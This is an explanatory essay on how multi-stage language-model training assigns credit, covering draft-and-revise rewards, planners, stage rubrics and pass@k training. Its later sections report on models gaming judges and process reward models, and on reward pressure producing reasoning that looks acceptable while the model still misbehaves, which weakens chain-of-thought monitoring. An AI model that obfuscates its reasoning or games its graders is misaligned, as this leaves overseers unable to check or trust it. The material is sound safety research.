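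Subtracting the draft's score, S₀, from the revision's credit doesn't change which revision of that draft gets the most credit, because S₀ is fixed before the revision begins. The subtraction matters because training compares eight attempts at the same picture, each with its own draft. If one revision lowers a drawing's score from 0.8 to 0.7 and another raises a drawing's score from 0.3 to 0.5, the harmful revision has the higher final score, S₁. Crediting the revision with S₁ alone should have the same effect on average, since S₀ is only a baseline, but differences in draft quality would add a lot of noise.

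### What the model learned

Tian and colleagues began with a model they had already trained to write one program for each picture. They trained one copy to draft and revise, and continued training another copy on single programs for the same number of rounds. The table shows the results on 945 new pictures.

| Training and output | Programs that ran | Average similarity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model, single program | 81.90% | 0.471 |
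| 100 more rounds on single programs | 88.25% | 0.514 |
| 100 rounds of drafting and revising, draft | 92.70% | 0.538 |
| The same model, revision | 92.80% | 0.545 |
| The same model, better of the two | 94.18% | 0.565 |

Most of the improvement was already in the draft, so a user would benefit from this training even without asking for a revision. But the comparison gave the new method an advantage. Both copies trained for the same number of rounds on the same pictures, but the one that drafted and revised wrote twice as many programs, and the training algorithm adjusted it 16 times per round instead of once. The other copy fell to 87.20% after another 25 rounds on single programs, so stopping too early doesn't alone explain the difference. The extra adjustments could still explain part of it.

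The model did learn something about revising. When both its programs ran, revision raised similarity by 0.0073 on average, compared with 0.0002 for the copy trained only on single programs. Both gains are small on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because revision helps some drawings and harms others. In a separate set of 150 pictures, drafts that scored below 0.4 gained 0.026 on average. The 30 drafts that scored at least 0.7 lost 0.024 on average, and only 7 of them improved. Keeping the better of the two drawings avoids this harm, which is possible here because the program can compare both with the target.

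### Four ways to divide the credit

Tian and colleagues also tried the other combinations of credits.

| Draft's credit | Revision's credit | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | S₁ − S₀ | Completed all 125 rounds |
| S₀ | S₁ − S₀ | Broke down after about 81 rounds |
| S₁ | S₁ | Broke down after about 25 rounds |
| S₀ | S₁ | Broke down after about 25 rounds |

In each breakdown, the revised programs grew longer until most of them hit the length limit before they were complete. In the two early breakdowns, every program soon failed to run, so all the scores were zero and there were no differences to learn from.

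Both early breakdowns happened when the revision's credit was S₁. To see how much this choice matters, the researchers recalculated the credits for 8,000 attempts from the successful run. Replacing S₁ − S₀ with S₁ switched 37.2% of the revisions from reward to penalty or from penalty to reward, and changed which revision earned the most credit in 74.5% of the groups of eight.

This is good evidence that S₁ is a noisier signal for revisions, but weaker evidence that it causes breakdowns. Each combination had only one run. Training also ignored any program that hit the length limit, so nothing directly discouraged the model from writing endless programs. That may have made a breakdown more likely under any noisy signal.

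Crediting the draft with S₀ means judging it as if it were finished. After 50 rounds, this had produced slightly better drafts than crediting it with S₁. Drafts for 135 of the 150 test pictures ran, compared with 134 under S₁, and their average similarity was 0.5095, compared with 0.4960. But revision then improved the drawings by only 0.0002, compared with 0.0098 under S₁. After 75 rounds, revision made the drawings worse by 0.0008 under S₀, but improved them by 0.0121 under S₁.

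These results fit the idea that a good draft is one the next stage can use. But the figures for revision leave out any picture where one of the two programs failed, so the 0.0098 comes from only 130 pictures. Within the successful run, revision's benefit also fell from 0.0121 after 75 rounds to −0.0012 after 100, then rose to 0.0065 after 125, so a difference of 0.01 between two runs could easily be chance. After 50 rounds, the extra gain from revision was smaller than the 0.0135 by which the drafts were behind, so judging the drafts as if they were finished had probably not harmed the final drawings by then.

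### When a good plan fails

In this experiment, the model revised each draft only once. If it revised a promising draft badly, the low S₁ counted against the draft. The same problem arises when a model plans its work and then carries out the plan.

*APEX-Searcher* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in models that answer questions by searching documents. Suppose a model is asked to name the maternal grandfather of the ancient king Antiochus X Eusebes. A sound plan is to identify his mother and then her father. If the model follows this plan but misreads a page about the mother, it gives the wrong answer. A reward based only on the answer will then discourage the plan as well as the misreading.

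Occasional bad luck of this kind averages out over many attempts. But if the model always fails at the second search, even a perfect plan will have a low expected final quality. The reward is then accurate for that model, but it trains the planner to avoid plans that would work well once its searching improved.

One remedy for bad luck is to carry out each plan several times. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) uses this approach to train a model that manages other language models. The manager splits a task into subtasks, then chooses how the other models will work on each one. For example, one model might work alone, several might debate, or one might review another's answer. A separate program decides which models to use.

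For each training task, the manager proposes several ways of splitting it. It then holds each split fixed and proposes several ways of working on the subtasks. If *Q* is the quality of the final result, and there are *k* ways of working for split *j*, the score for the split is the average

Q̄ⱼ = (Qⱼ₁ + Qⱼ₂ + … + Qⱼₖ) / k

The split's credit is this average minus the average for all the splits. Each way of working gets credit based only on how much better or worse it does than the others with the same split.

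For example, suppose split A gives results of 1, 1, 0 and 1, and split B gives 0, 1, 0 and 0. Split A averages 0.75 and B averages 0.25, so their credits relative to the overall average of 0.5 are 0.25 and −0.25. The one failure with split A counts mainly against the way of working that failed, which gets a credit of 0 − 0.75, or −0.75, rather than against the split. The way of working that succeeded with split B gets 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, even though B was probably the worse split.

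This nested sampling makes the ranking of plans more reliable. Suppose one plan succeeds 70% of the time and another 40%. If a developer tries each plan once, the better one scores higher only 42% of the time, and they tie 46% of the time. With four tries each, the better plan scores higher 71% of the time. But four tries take four times as much computation, which the developer could have used to try more plans.

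Wu and Lu kept the total number of tries the same when they tested the parts of their method. The table shows the average score on eight sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and travel planning.

| Version | Average score | Calls to other models per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Splits the task and chooses how to work in one go | 48.5 | 6.29 |
| Makes the two decisions separately | 49.2 | 7.33 |
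| Also learns how well the available models suit each subtask | 49.6 | 7.52 |
| Also gets separate credit from nested sampling | 51.9 | 7.78 |
| Also pays a penalty for each call | 51.5 | 5.35 |

Separate credit gave the largest improvement, 2.3 points, while dividing the decision into two stages gave only 0.7. This is some evidence that stages are most useful when each has its own credit. The penalty for calls applies only to the choice of how to work, because that is the decision that makes a task require many calls.

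Much of the benefit seems to come from splitting tasks better. With the learned splits, the average was still 50.4 when a single model handled every subtask, with only 1.68 calls per task.

The manager trained with six particular models, but the splits it learned seem to suit others too. With four models it had never worked with, it scored 50.2, compared with 40.8 for the best of those four working alone.

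### Separate standards for thinking and drawing

Nested sampling also lets developers use a different standard for each stage. *Think-Then-Generate* (Kou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator made up of a language model and a diffusion model. Normally the language model only turns the user's prompt into numbers for the diffusion model. Given the prompt "Holiday celebrating the birth of Jesus Christ", the original system drew Jesus. In the new system, the language model first infers that the user wants a Christmas scene and writes a more detailed prompt, and the diffusion model draws the image from that.

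The language model writes several new prompts for each request, and the diffusion model generates several images from each prompt. A new prompt's reward is how well its images match the user's request on average. The diffusion model's reward also includes how attractive and physically plausible each image is, and each image is compared only with others from the same prompt.

In one training example, the user asked for a traditional food of the Dragon Boat Festival, and the language model chose dumplings, which the researchers count as a mistake. If the diffusion model drew the dumplings well, it did its job. All the images from the language model's prompt show dumplings, so the mistake hardly affects how they compare with one another. But it lowers their average match with the request, which reduces the language model's reward.

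Both rewards come from the finished images, so nobody has to judge the language model's reasoning directly. But the developers have to decide which qualities of an image each stage is responsible for. That is fairly easy here because two separate models do the work and only the new prompt passes between them. The division isn't perfect, though. An image may fail to match the request because the diffusion model couldn't draw what the prompt described.

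The researchers tested the system on prompts that require reasoning or general knowledge. WISE and T2I-ReasonBench are two sets of such prompts.

| Version of the image generator | WISE (0 to 1) | T2I-ReasonBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.61 | 57.8 |
| Instructed to reason first | 0.65 | 60.9 |
| Trained on examples of reasoning | 0.74 | 66.1 |
| Also trained with the two rewards | 0.79 | 68.3 |

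The examples of reasoning account for more of the improvement than the rewards do. But the rewards alone raised accuracy from 60.9% to 66.9%, so the benefits of the two kinds of training partly overlap.

The 68.3% accuracy came from training the language model first and the diffusion model afterwards. Training both in every round gave 69.8%. Kou and colleagues suggest that training the models together helps each adapt to the other. The two don't seem to have settled into a poor combination, which can happen when stages learn together.

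However, Kou and colleagues did not train a version in which both models shared one reward, so their results show that the whole method works, but not that separate rewards are the reason.

### Comparing a plan with a model answer

A developer can also reward a plan without carrying it out. Chen and colleagues did this by comparing each plan with one that a person had written for the same question. A program matches the questions in the two plans by similarity of meaning, so the wording can differ. If the model's plan has *n* questions, the human plan has *m*, and *M* of them match, the reward is

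2M / (n + m)

For the question about Antiochus, the human plan might ask who his mother was and who her father was. A plan with the same two questions gets a reward of 4/4, or 1. An untrained model added a third, unnecessary question about how the person identified was related to Antiochus. If its first two questions matched, it would get 4/5, or 0.8. So a model can't raise its reward by listing every possible question.

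This reward doesn't depend on how well the model searches, and the developer gets it immediately. But people have to write the human plans first, and Chen and colleagues used 10,473 questions that came with such plans. The reward also ignores the order of the questions, so a plan that puts the question about the father before the one identifying the mother could still get full marks. A sound plan that takes a different route will get a low reward if its questions don't match those in the human plan.

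Chen and colleagues taught the model to carry out plans separately by having it imitate 14,604 successful searches. They argue that imitation suits this stage because searching follows regular patterns, while a question can have many good plans. With this trained searcher, rewarding the plans raised the share of correct answers across four sets of questions from 33.6% to 37.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 24.2% to 33.5% for one with 3 billion.

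When neither stage had any training, making the smaller model plan first lowered its score slightly, from 13.4% to 12.6%. A bad plan can be worse than none because the later stage builds on its mistakes.

These experiments show that the plan reward helps, but not that it works better than a reward for the final answer, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a planner with that reward. Their larger model averaged 37.6%, compared with 34.5% for StepSearch, a competing system. But on MuSiQue, the question set that supplied the human plans, StepSearch scored 22.6% and their model scored 16.4%.

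### A separate marking scheme for each stage

A plan for a long piece of research is harder to compare with a model answer, because there may be no standard way to approach the question. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) trains a research assistant that searches the web and writes long, referenced answers. The assistant works in four stages: planning, research, reviewing the evidence and writing the answer. A language model judges each stage against criteria specific to that stage, rather than against a model answer.

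For each question, the assistant makes several attempts. The judge compares them and writes a rubric, or list of criteria, for each stage. It might ask whether a plan covers the main parts of the question, or whether the review noticed missing evidence. It then gives each stage of each attempt a score from 0 to 1. A stage's credit is its own score plus a share of the scores of the stages after it. For planning, for example, this is

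credit = R₁ + λ₂R₂ + λ₃R₃ + λ₄R₄

where R₁ to R₄ are the scores for the four stages and each λ sets how much a later stage counts. The training algorithm then compares the credit for each plan with the credits for the other plans for the same question. This is roughly what Nancy Sommers wanted from teachers, who would respond to a draft by different standards from a finished essay, but with part of the final mark added.

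Unlike the score for a first drawing, these stage scores don't cancel out. Suppose there are only two stages, planning and writing, and a plan's credit is its own score plus the score of the answer it leads to. One plan scores 0.9 and its answer 0.5, for a total of 1.4. Another scores 0.5 and its answer 0.8, for a total of 1.3. Training will favour the first plan, which the judge scored higher, although it led to the worse answer.

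This may be the right choice if the judge noticed something about the plan that the answer's score misses, but it is the wrong choice if the judge was merely impressed by a plan that looked thorough. Li and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off, in which stage scores bring training closer to the ideal when the information missing from the final score outweighs the judge's errors. The proof doesn't show which is larger in practice.

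A model in training may also learn to raise its scores from the judge without improving its work. With some process reward models, rewards have risen while accuracy fell, and the same could happen with a judge of plans. Li and colleagues take two precautions. The assistant writes criteria to guide its own work, but the judge never scores it by those criteria, so the assistant can't raise its score by writing easy ones. The judge also keeps adding new criteria and drops those that no longer separate good attempts from bad ones. This makes it harder for the assistant to keep exploiting one criterion, but the judge could still write a new one that rewards the same superficial quality.

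Someone also has to draw the boundaries between the stages. Li and colleagues first trained the assistant on examples that labelled each stage, and discarded any that broke the pattern. The stages still overlap. The assistant may change its plan during the research stage, after reading the first search results. The better plan then counts towards the credit for research, while the credit for planning still depends on the original plan.

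Training with rewards raised the assistant's average score on four tests from 49.2 to 55.5. DR Tulu, an earlier assistant of the same size, had reached 53.6 after longer training. But the new assistant also learned from examples with labelled stages and from a second kind of training, in which it wrote advice for itself based on past attempts.

To separate these effects, the researchers started four training runs from the same point. Scoring every stage gave a better average than scoring only the answer, and so did adding the written advice. Using both gave the best average. This is the most direct evidence here that stage scores can help with open-ended writing, though each version was trained only once and each test used 100 questions. The stage scores and the share of credit from later stages also changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

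### When the stages improve but the answers don't

The weights given to each stage's score are usually guesses. Yang and Chen (2026), in *Policy-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Spatial Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, try to set them from the results. They train models to answer questions about where things are in a picture. A model describes what it sees, breaks the question into parts and draws a conclusion. A judge scores each stage against a reference solution, and the reward combines these three scores with whether the answer is correct. Every stage of an attempt gets the same combined reward, so a good description gets less credit if the conclusion is poor.

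Even so, stage scores can help when every attempt at a hard question fails, because an attempt that described the picture correctly still gets a higher reward than one that didn't.

But higher stage scores did not always bring better answers. In one of the three models Yang and Chen trained, stage scores rose during training while answer accuracy went up and down. In another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training with a standard process reward model with fixed weights lowered the average score from 54.2 to 52.8, while training on the answer alone raised it to 54.7.

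Yang and Chen therefore adjust the weights during training. Using questions that the model answered correctly in some attempts and wrongly in others, they estimate how strongly each stage's score correlates with a correct answer. They give more weight to stages with a stronger correlation. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three training algorithms, in a longer version of the training.

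| Training algorithm | Answer only | Stages, fixed weights | Stages, adjusted weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 55.64 | 55.22 | 56.25 |
| DAPO | 56.31 | 53.38 | 53.97 |
| GSPO | 55.46 | 52.75 | 54.67 |

Adjusting the weights helped with all three algorithms, for this model and the other two. But with two of the algorithms, this model still did best when the reward ignored the stages. The averages come from 1,600 questions, so differences of about a point could be chance, but the gap of more than two points with DAPO is less likely to be.

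In all three models, the conclusion started with a third of the weight given to the stages and ended up with 58–69%. This may reflect the conclusion's importance, but it may also result from the method. Yang and Chen estimate the three connections together, which in effect compares attempts whose other stages scored equally well. If an accurate description of the picture helps mainly by leading to a better conclusion, comparing attempts with equally good conclusions will hide most of that help.

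## How should a stage be rewarded if it only supplies candidates?

Some stages produce many candidates so that a later stage can choose one. A designer may draw twenty logos for a client, or a language model may write eight programs so that a developer can keep one that passes the tests. Nobody uses the rejected candidates, so it hardly matters how bad they are. The proposing stage has done its job if at least one candidate is good, and rewarding it for the candidates' average quality can make it less likely to produce a good one.

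For problems with right or wrong answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose model P solves each of two problems half the time. Model Q always solves the first but solves the second only one time in ten. The table shows each model's average success if a perfect checker picks out any right answer.

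| Attempts per problem | Model P | Model Q |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.595 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.785 |

Q has the better average, but P does better when each model gets two attempts, because Q's extra attempts at the first problem add nothing. Rewarding each attempt separately favours Q because it treats every candidate as the final answer. Similarly, a novice who averaged 5.2 from the rough draft and 6 from the polished one would average about 6.2 if she wrote two rough drafts and handed in the better essay.

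### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Training on final answers might turn a model like P into one like Q. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested language models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original (base) models caught up and usually overtook them.

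The table shows one model's results on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement with one attempt and almost no loss with 256. The next 300 steps raised the one-attempt score by 3.2 points but lowered the 256-attempt score by 4.4. The training algorithm also made a difference. Three of the six algorithms compared solved 26.8–28.1% of the problems with one attempt and stayed just above the base model with 256 attempts, at 69.2–69.7%.

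With so many attempts, a model can also guess right. One of the tests was AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems, after removing problems whose answers seemed easy to guess. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the trained model for four of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

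They concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't teach it new ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objected that pass@k counts right answers even when the reasoning is faulty. It proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning, and argued that training does encourage such reasoning.

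*Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested this reply in a mathematics experiment with 100 training steps. When the prompt suppressed the model's usual reasoning, training produced large gains on the stricter measure, but these mostly restored what the untrained model could already do when allowed to reason. When the trained and untrained models were both allowed to reason, training raised accuracy with one attempt by 7.2 points and shortened the answers by a quarter, but did not expand the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts.

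*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of new abilities. It tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during training. The model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so its total still fell. Some of the new successes may have been within the base model's reach, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. Even so, a falling total doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new.

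They also explain why the losses occur. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model will almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem therefore can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model concentrate on the solutions it already prefers.

When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. There were no successes to reinforce, so training made the failed attempts less likely and other attempts more likely. A method based on this idea raised single-attempt accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at 78.5%, while REINFORCE lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. Preserving the range of solutions meant giving up some single-attempt accuracy, since group relative policy optimization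 reached 39.6%.

Much of the narrowing may happen at the first move. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Training changed the probabilities of opening approaches 11 to 16 times as much as those of later calculations. The model could still carry out approaches it had stopped choosing. Changes aimed at the opening restored up to 38% of solution coverage without reducing single-attempt accuracy.

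Not every experiment finds narrowing. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), three training methods all beat a small base model at every number of attempts up to 32. But group relative policy optimization's lead over the base model shrank from 23.3 points with one attempt to 6.7 with 32, so the base model might still overtake it with hundreds of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting the problems that the base model solves and the trained model doesn't. A developer who looks only at average accuracy won't see these losses, even though repeated attempts help most on rarely solved problems.

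### Rewarding a set of attempts

Developers can also train a model for the way they will use it. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) does this for best-of-N, in which a checker picks one of a model's N answers. The trained models learned to mix their best answers with more varied ones.

For pass@k, the simplest method is to reward attempts in groups. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) divide the attempts at a problem into groups of *k* and give every attempt the reward of the best one in its group. Some wrong attempts are therefore rewarded too, but right attempts still earn more on average because their group always succeeds. When the researchers instead rewarded wrong attempts at random, the model got worse.

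An attempt's reward then depends partly on which group it happens to be in. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, remove this luck by averaging over every possible group. If the model makes *n* attempts, the rewards are

right attempt: k/n

wrong attempt: (k/n) × the chance that k − 1 of the other attempts, picked at random, include a right one

With eight attempts and *k* = 4, a right attempt gets a reward of 0.5. If only one attempt is right, each wrong attempt gets 0.21, so training strongly favours the right one. If four are right, each wrong attempt gets 0.49. Training then hardly distinguishes right attempts from wrong ones, because another right answer adds little when the model already has several.

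The table compares training for one attempt (*k* = 1) with training for eight (*k* = 8). It shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and within 16 attempts.

| Model and test | k = 1: one attempt | k = 1: 16 attempts | k = 8: one attempt | k = 8: 16 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 42.6 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 61.9 |
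| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 | 61.0 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 | 72.8 | 63.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 3.3 | 8.0 | 29.7 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and programming, training for eight attempts lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.8 points with one attempt and raised them by 5 to 11 with 16. On the puzzles, which were very hard for these models, it raised both scores. Gemma found at least one right answer for only 12% of its training puzzles when trained for one attempt, compared with 84% when trained for eight. A model can't learn from right answers it never produces, so varied candidates can be useful in training even if users will see only one.

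This suggests training for many attempts first and for one attempt later. Walder and Karkhanis used *k* = 8 for 1,500 steps and *k* = 1 after that, and the model solved more problems when given several attempts and did no worse when given one. Chen, Qin and colleagues tried the same order on logic puzzles and similar tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.8% with one attempt, compared with 12.9% after ordinary training alone. A 32-billion-parameter model gained less, scoring 46.8% compared with 45.2%.

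The smaller model improved most on code-breaking puzzles, rising from 14.0% to 96.9% in the second phase. The larger model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary training alone, so the first phase may help mainly when a model is too weak to find right answers by itself.

It is odd that training for several attempts should ever reduce success with one, because on any single problem both improve when *p* rises. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace the conflict to differences between problems. Compared with ordinary training, pass@k training multiplies the weight of each problem by

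k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

With *k* = 8, this factor is 3.8 for a problem the model solves one time in ten and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so changes that help with hard problems can hurt performance on easier ones. In five training runs with *k* = 8, success within eight attempts rose by 1.65 points on average, while success on a single attempt fell by 2.40.

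When Barakat and colleagues analyzed another model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones and reversed the overall direction of training. They left out problems of medium difficulty, which probably made the conflict between easy and hard problems look stronger than it would in ordinary training.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the best policy for pass@k when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and the solution contains the same multiplier. For *k* = 8, the multiplier exceeds 1 only on problems that the resulting policy solves less than about 26% of the time. On problems it solves more often, the push towards right answers is weaker than in ordinary training. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) deals with graded results, where the best score in the set counts, and adjusts the credits to average zero so that training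 is more stable.

### When the checker makes mistakes

A good candidate is useful only if the next stage selects it. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one right answer grew as a model made more attempts, but common methods of choosing an answer did not always improve as much. For example, choosing the most frequent answer will usually miss a right answer that appears once in a hundred attempts.

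*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts right candidates with probability τ and wrong ones with probability *f*. If a program makes *N* attempts and submits one that the checker accepted, its chance of submitting a right answer is

[τp / s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], where s = τp + f(1 − p)

The first bracket is the chance that an accepted candidate is right, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate. The table shows the results for models P and Q, with eight attempts and a checker that accepts every right answer.

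| Wrong answers accepted | Model P | Model Q |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.996 | 0.785 |
| 10% | 0.908 | 0.714 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.591 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.550 |

P outperforms Q until the checker accepts about 78% of wrong answers. If the checker accepts everything, the choice is random, so the average quality of the candidates matters again and Q is better. The right reward for the proposer therefore depends on how good the checker is.

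Variety gives the checker more chances to err. Suppose all eight candidates are wrong, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers but always gives the same verdict on the same answer. If the candidates are identical, the chance that it accepts at least one is 10%. If they are all different and its errors are independent, the chance is 57%. A proposer trained for variety may therefore need a stricter checker.

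An answer that passes after many failures deserves more suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates the chance that an accepted answer is wrong by dividing the share of all attempts that are wrong but accepted by the share that are accepted. Suppose a checker accepts all right answers and 1% of wrong ones. An accepted answer is then wrong about 3% of the time if one attempt in four passes, but about 64% of the time if only one in 64 does. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers also found more false ones among those that had taken more attempts.

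If a false answer does harm, it may be best to stop early or not try at all. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers programs that pass their tests but contain subtle bugs. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be faulty. If a faulty program does enough harm compared with the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts is zero.

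*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) rewards proposing and checking separately. The proposer's reward is based on pass@k. The checker gets 1 for a correct verdict, −0.3 for rejecting a right answer and −0.8 for accepting a wrong one. The larger penalty for accepting a wrong answer makes sense when there are many candidates, because that mistake can end the search, whereas another right answer may turn up after a mistaken rejection.

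### The best idea in a brainstorm

People looking for new product ideas also need a few very good ones more than a high average. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) compared two ways of finding such ideas. They asked 44 students, in groups of four, to invent products for the student market. Each group worked together on one task for 30 minutes. Its members worked on another task alone for ten minutes and then together for 20. After each task, the group chose its five best ideas.

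The students produced 443 ideas. At least 20 business students rated the business value of each idea, and at least 44 potential customers said how likely they were to buy the product.

| Average rating from 1 to 10 | Together throughout | Alone first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Business value, all ideas | 4.52 | 4.79 |
| Business value, best five | 5.18 | 6.03 |
| Business value, five chosen by the group | 4.77 | 4.63 |
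| Likelihood of buying, all ideas | 4.58 | 4.93 |
| Likelihood of buying, best five | 5.30 | 6.20 |
| Likelihood of buying, five chosen by the group | 4.63 | 4.95 |

When people worked alone before working as a group, the average quality of their ideas rose a little and the quality of the best five rose much more. The main reason is probably that groups produced about 28 ideas this way, compared with 12 when they worked together throughout. The researchers found no consistent difference in how much the ideas varied in quality. The advantage among the best five may be somewhat exaggerated, because a longer list is more likely to include ideas whose high scores came from generous raters.

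The groups then lost most of this advantage by choosing ideas that were rated about as highly as their average idea. When members had worked alone first, the groups' rankings correlated with the outside ratings at only 0.16 to 0.18, and when they had worked together throughout, the correlation was not clearly different from zero. Berg's participants also misjudged their own early ideas, though they had to predict how good an idea would become after development.

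Girotra and colleagues found that the rankings people made alone, before any discussion, agreed better with the outside ratings than the groups' rankings did. Each person had ranked only their own ideas, so these rankings couldn't have replaced the group's choice. But a group could ask its members to rate one another's ideas separately before discussing them.

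## What if a stage has a purpose that the product does not show?

The ideas in a brainstorm matter only because one of them may become the final product. A model's written reasoning can also matter to people who have no use for its answer, because they may read it to check how the model reached a conclusion or whether it is about to do something harmful. A score for the answer doesn't measure how useful the reasoning is for either purpose, so training on that score can improve the answers while the reasoning becomes useless to its readers.

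A "chain of thought" is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Because it is in human language, people or other models can monitor it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued for this monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They recommend using it alongside other safety methods because, like every other known way of overseeing AI, it misses some misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers.

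Korbak and colleagues also warn that this opportunity may be fragile. Language models first learn by imitating human text, so their reasoning starts out readable, but a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep it that way. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems whether it reasons in plain English or in a private shorthand. Both styles earn the same reward on average, so training favours neither, and the model's style can drift. If the model solves 82% with the shorthand, training favours the shorthand. A reader might gladly give up two points of accuracy to be able to follow the reasoning, but the reward depends only on correct answers.

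### What DeepSeek paid for one language

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using checks on its answers and their format, and its responses became hard to read. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* quotes DeepSeek's complaint of "poor readability, and language mixing", with several languages in one response. For R1, the developers first trained the model on thousands of long examples of reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language. If that language is English and 90 out of 100 words are English, the reward is 0.9.

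The developers tested this reward by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model gradually mixed languages more without the reward, but its language stayed consistent with it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward made little difference to performance in mathematics and slightly lowered it in programming. The developers accepted the loss because people prefer output they can read.

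That loss is small, but the result comes from one small model, and the reward measures something much narrower than readability. Reasoning in perfect English can still be impossible to follow, and even reasoning that is easy to follow can leave out whatever decided the answer.

### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

A developer could go further and reward reasoning that a judge finds clear, careful and well-intentioned. The model can then raise its score by reasoning better, or by describing the same reasoning in a way the judge likes. Similarly, a student whose teacher grades her notes can take better notes, or she can write out a neat set after finishing her essay. If she writes them afterward, the teacher can no longer use the notes to see how she worked.

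OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes a test of rewarding models based on their reasoning. A little training with this reward made models more capable and better behaved. After too much, their reasoning looked better, but they still misbehaved at a significant rate. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up possible gains from strong rewards on the reasoning so that it remains worth reading.

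Grading only the answer doesn't fully protect the reasoning from training pressure. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two reasons. A model that learns to write acceptable-looking answers may start to write its reasoning the same way. Acceptable-looking reasoning may also make an acceptable-looking answer more likely, in which case training reinforces both. In REINFORCE, for example, the final reward applies to every token, including those in the reasoning.

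DeepSeek's language reward seems safer than a judge's opinion because it counts words in the right language, whatever they mean. A model that writes an awkward thought in that language can't earn more by leaving it out. Process reward models score content, so they put more pressure on what the model writes.

It isn't clear how much pressure on reasoning it takes to do harm. OpenAI aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning, but disclosed that it accidentally did so for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough pressure to do damage. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* calls the earlier evidence on reinforcement learning inconsistent. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a reward that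 fails to capture what the developer wants can also make reasoning harder to monitor.

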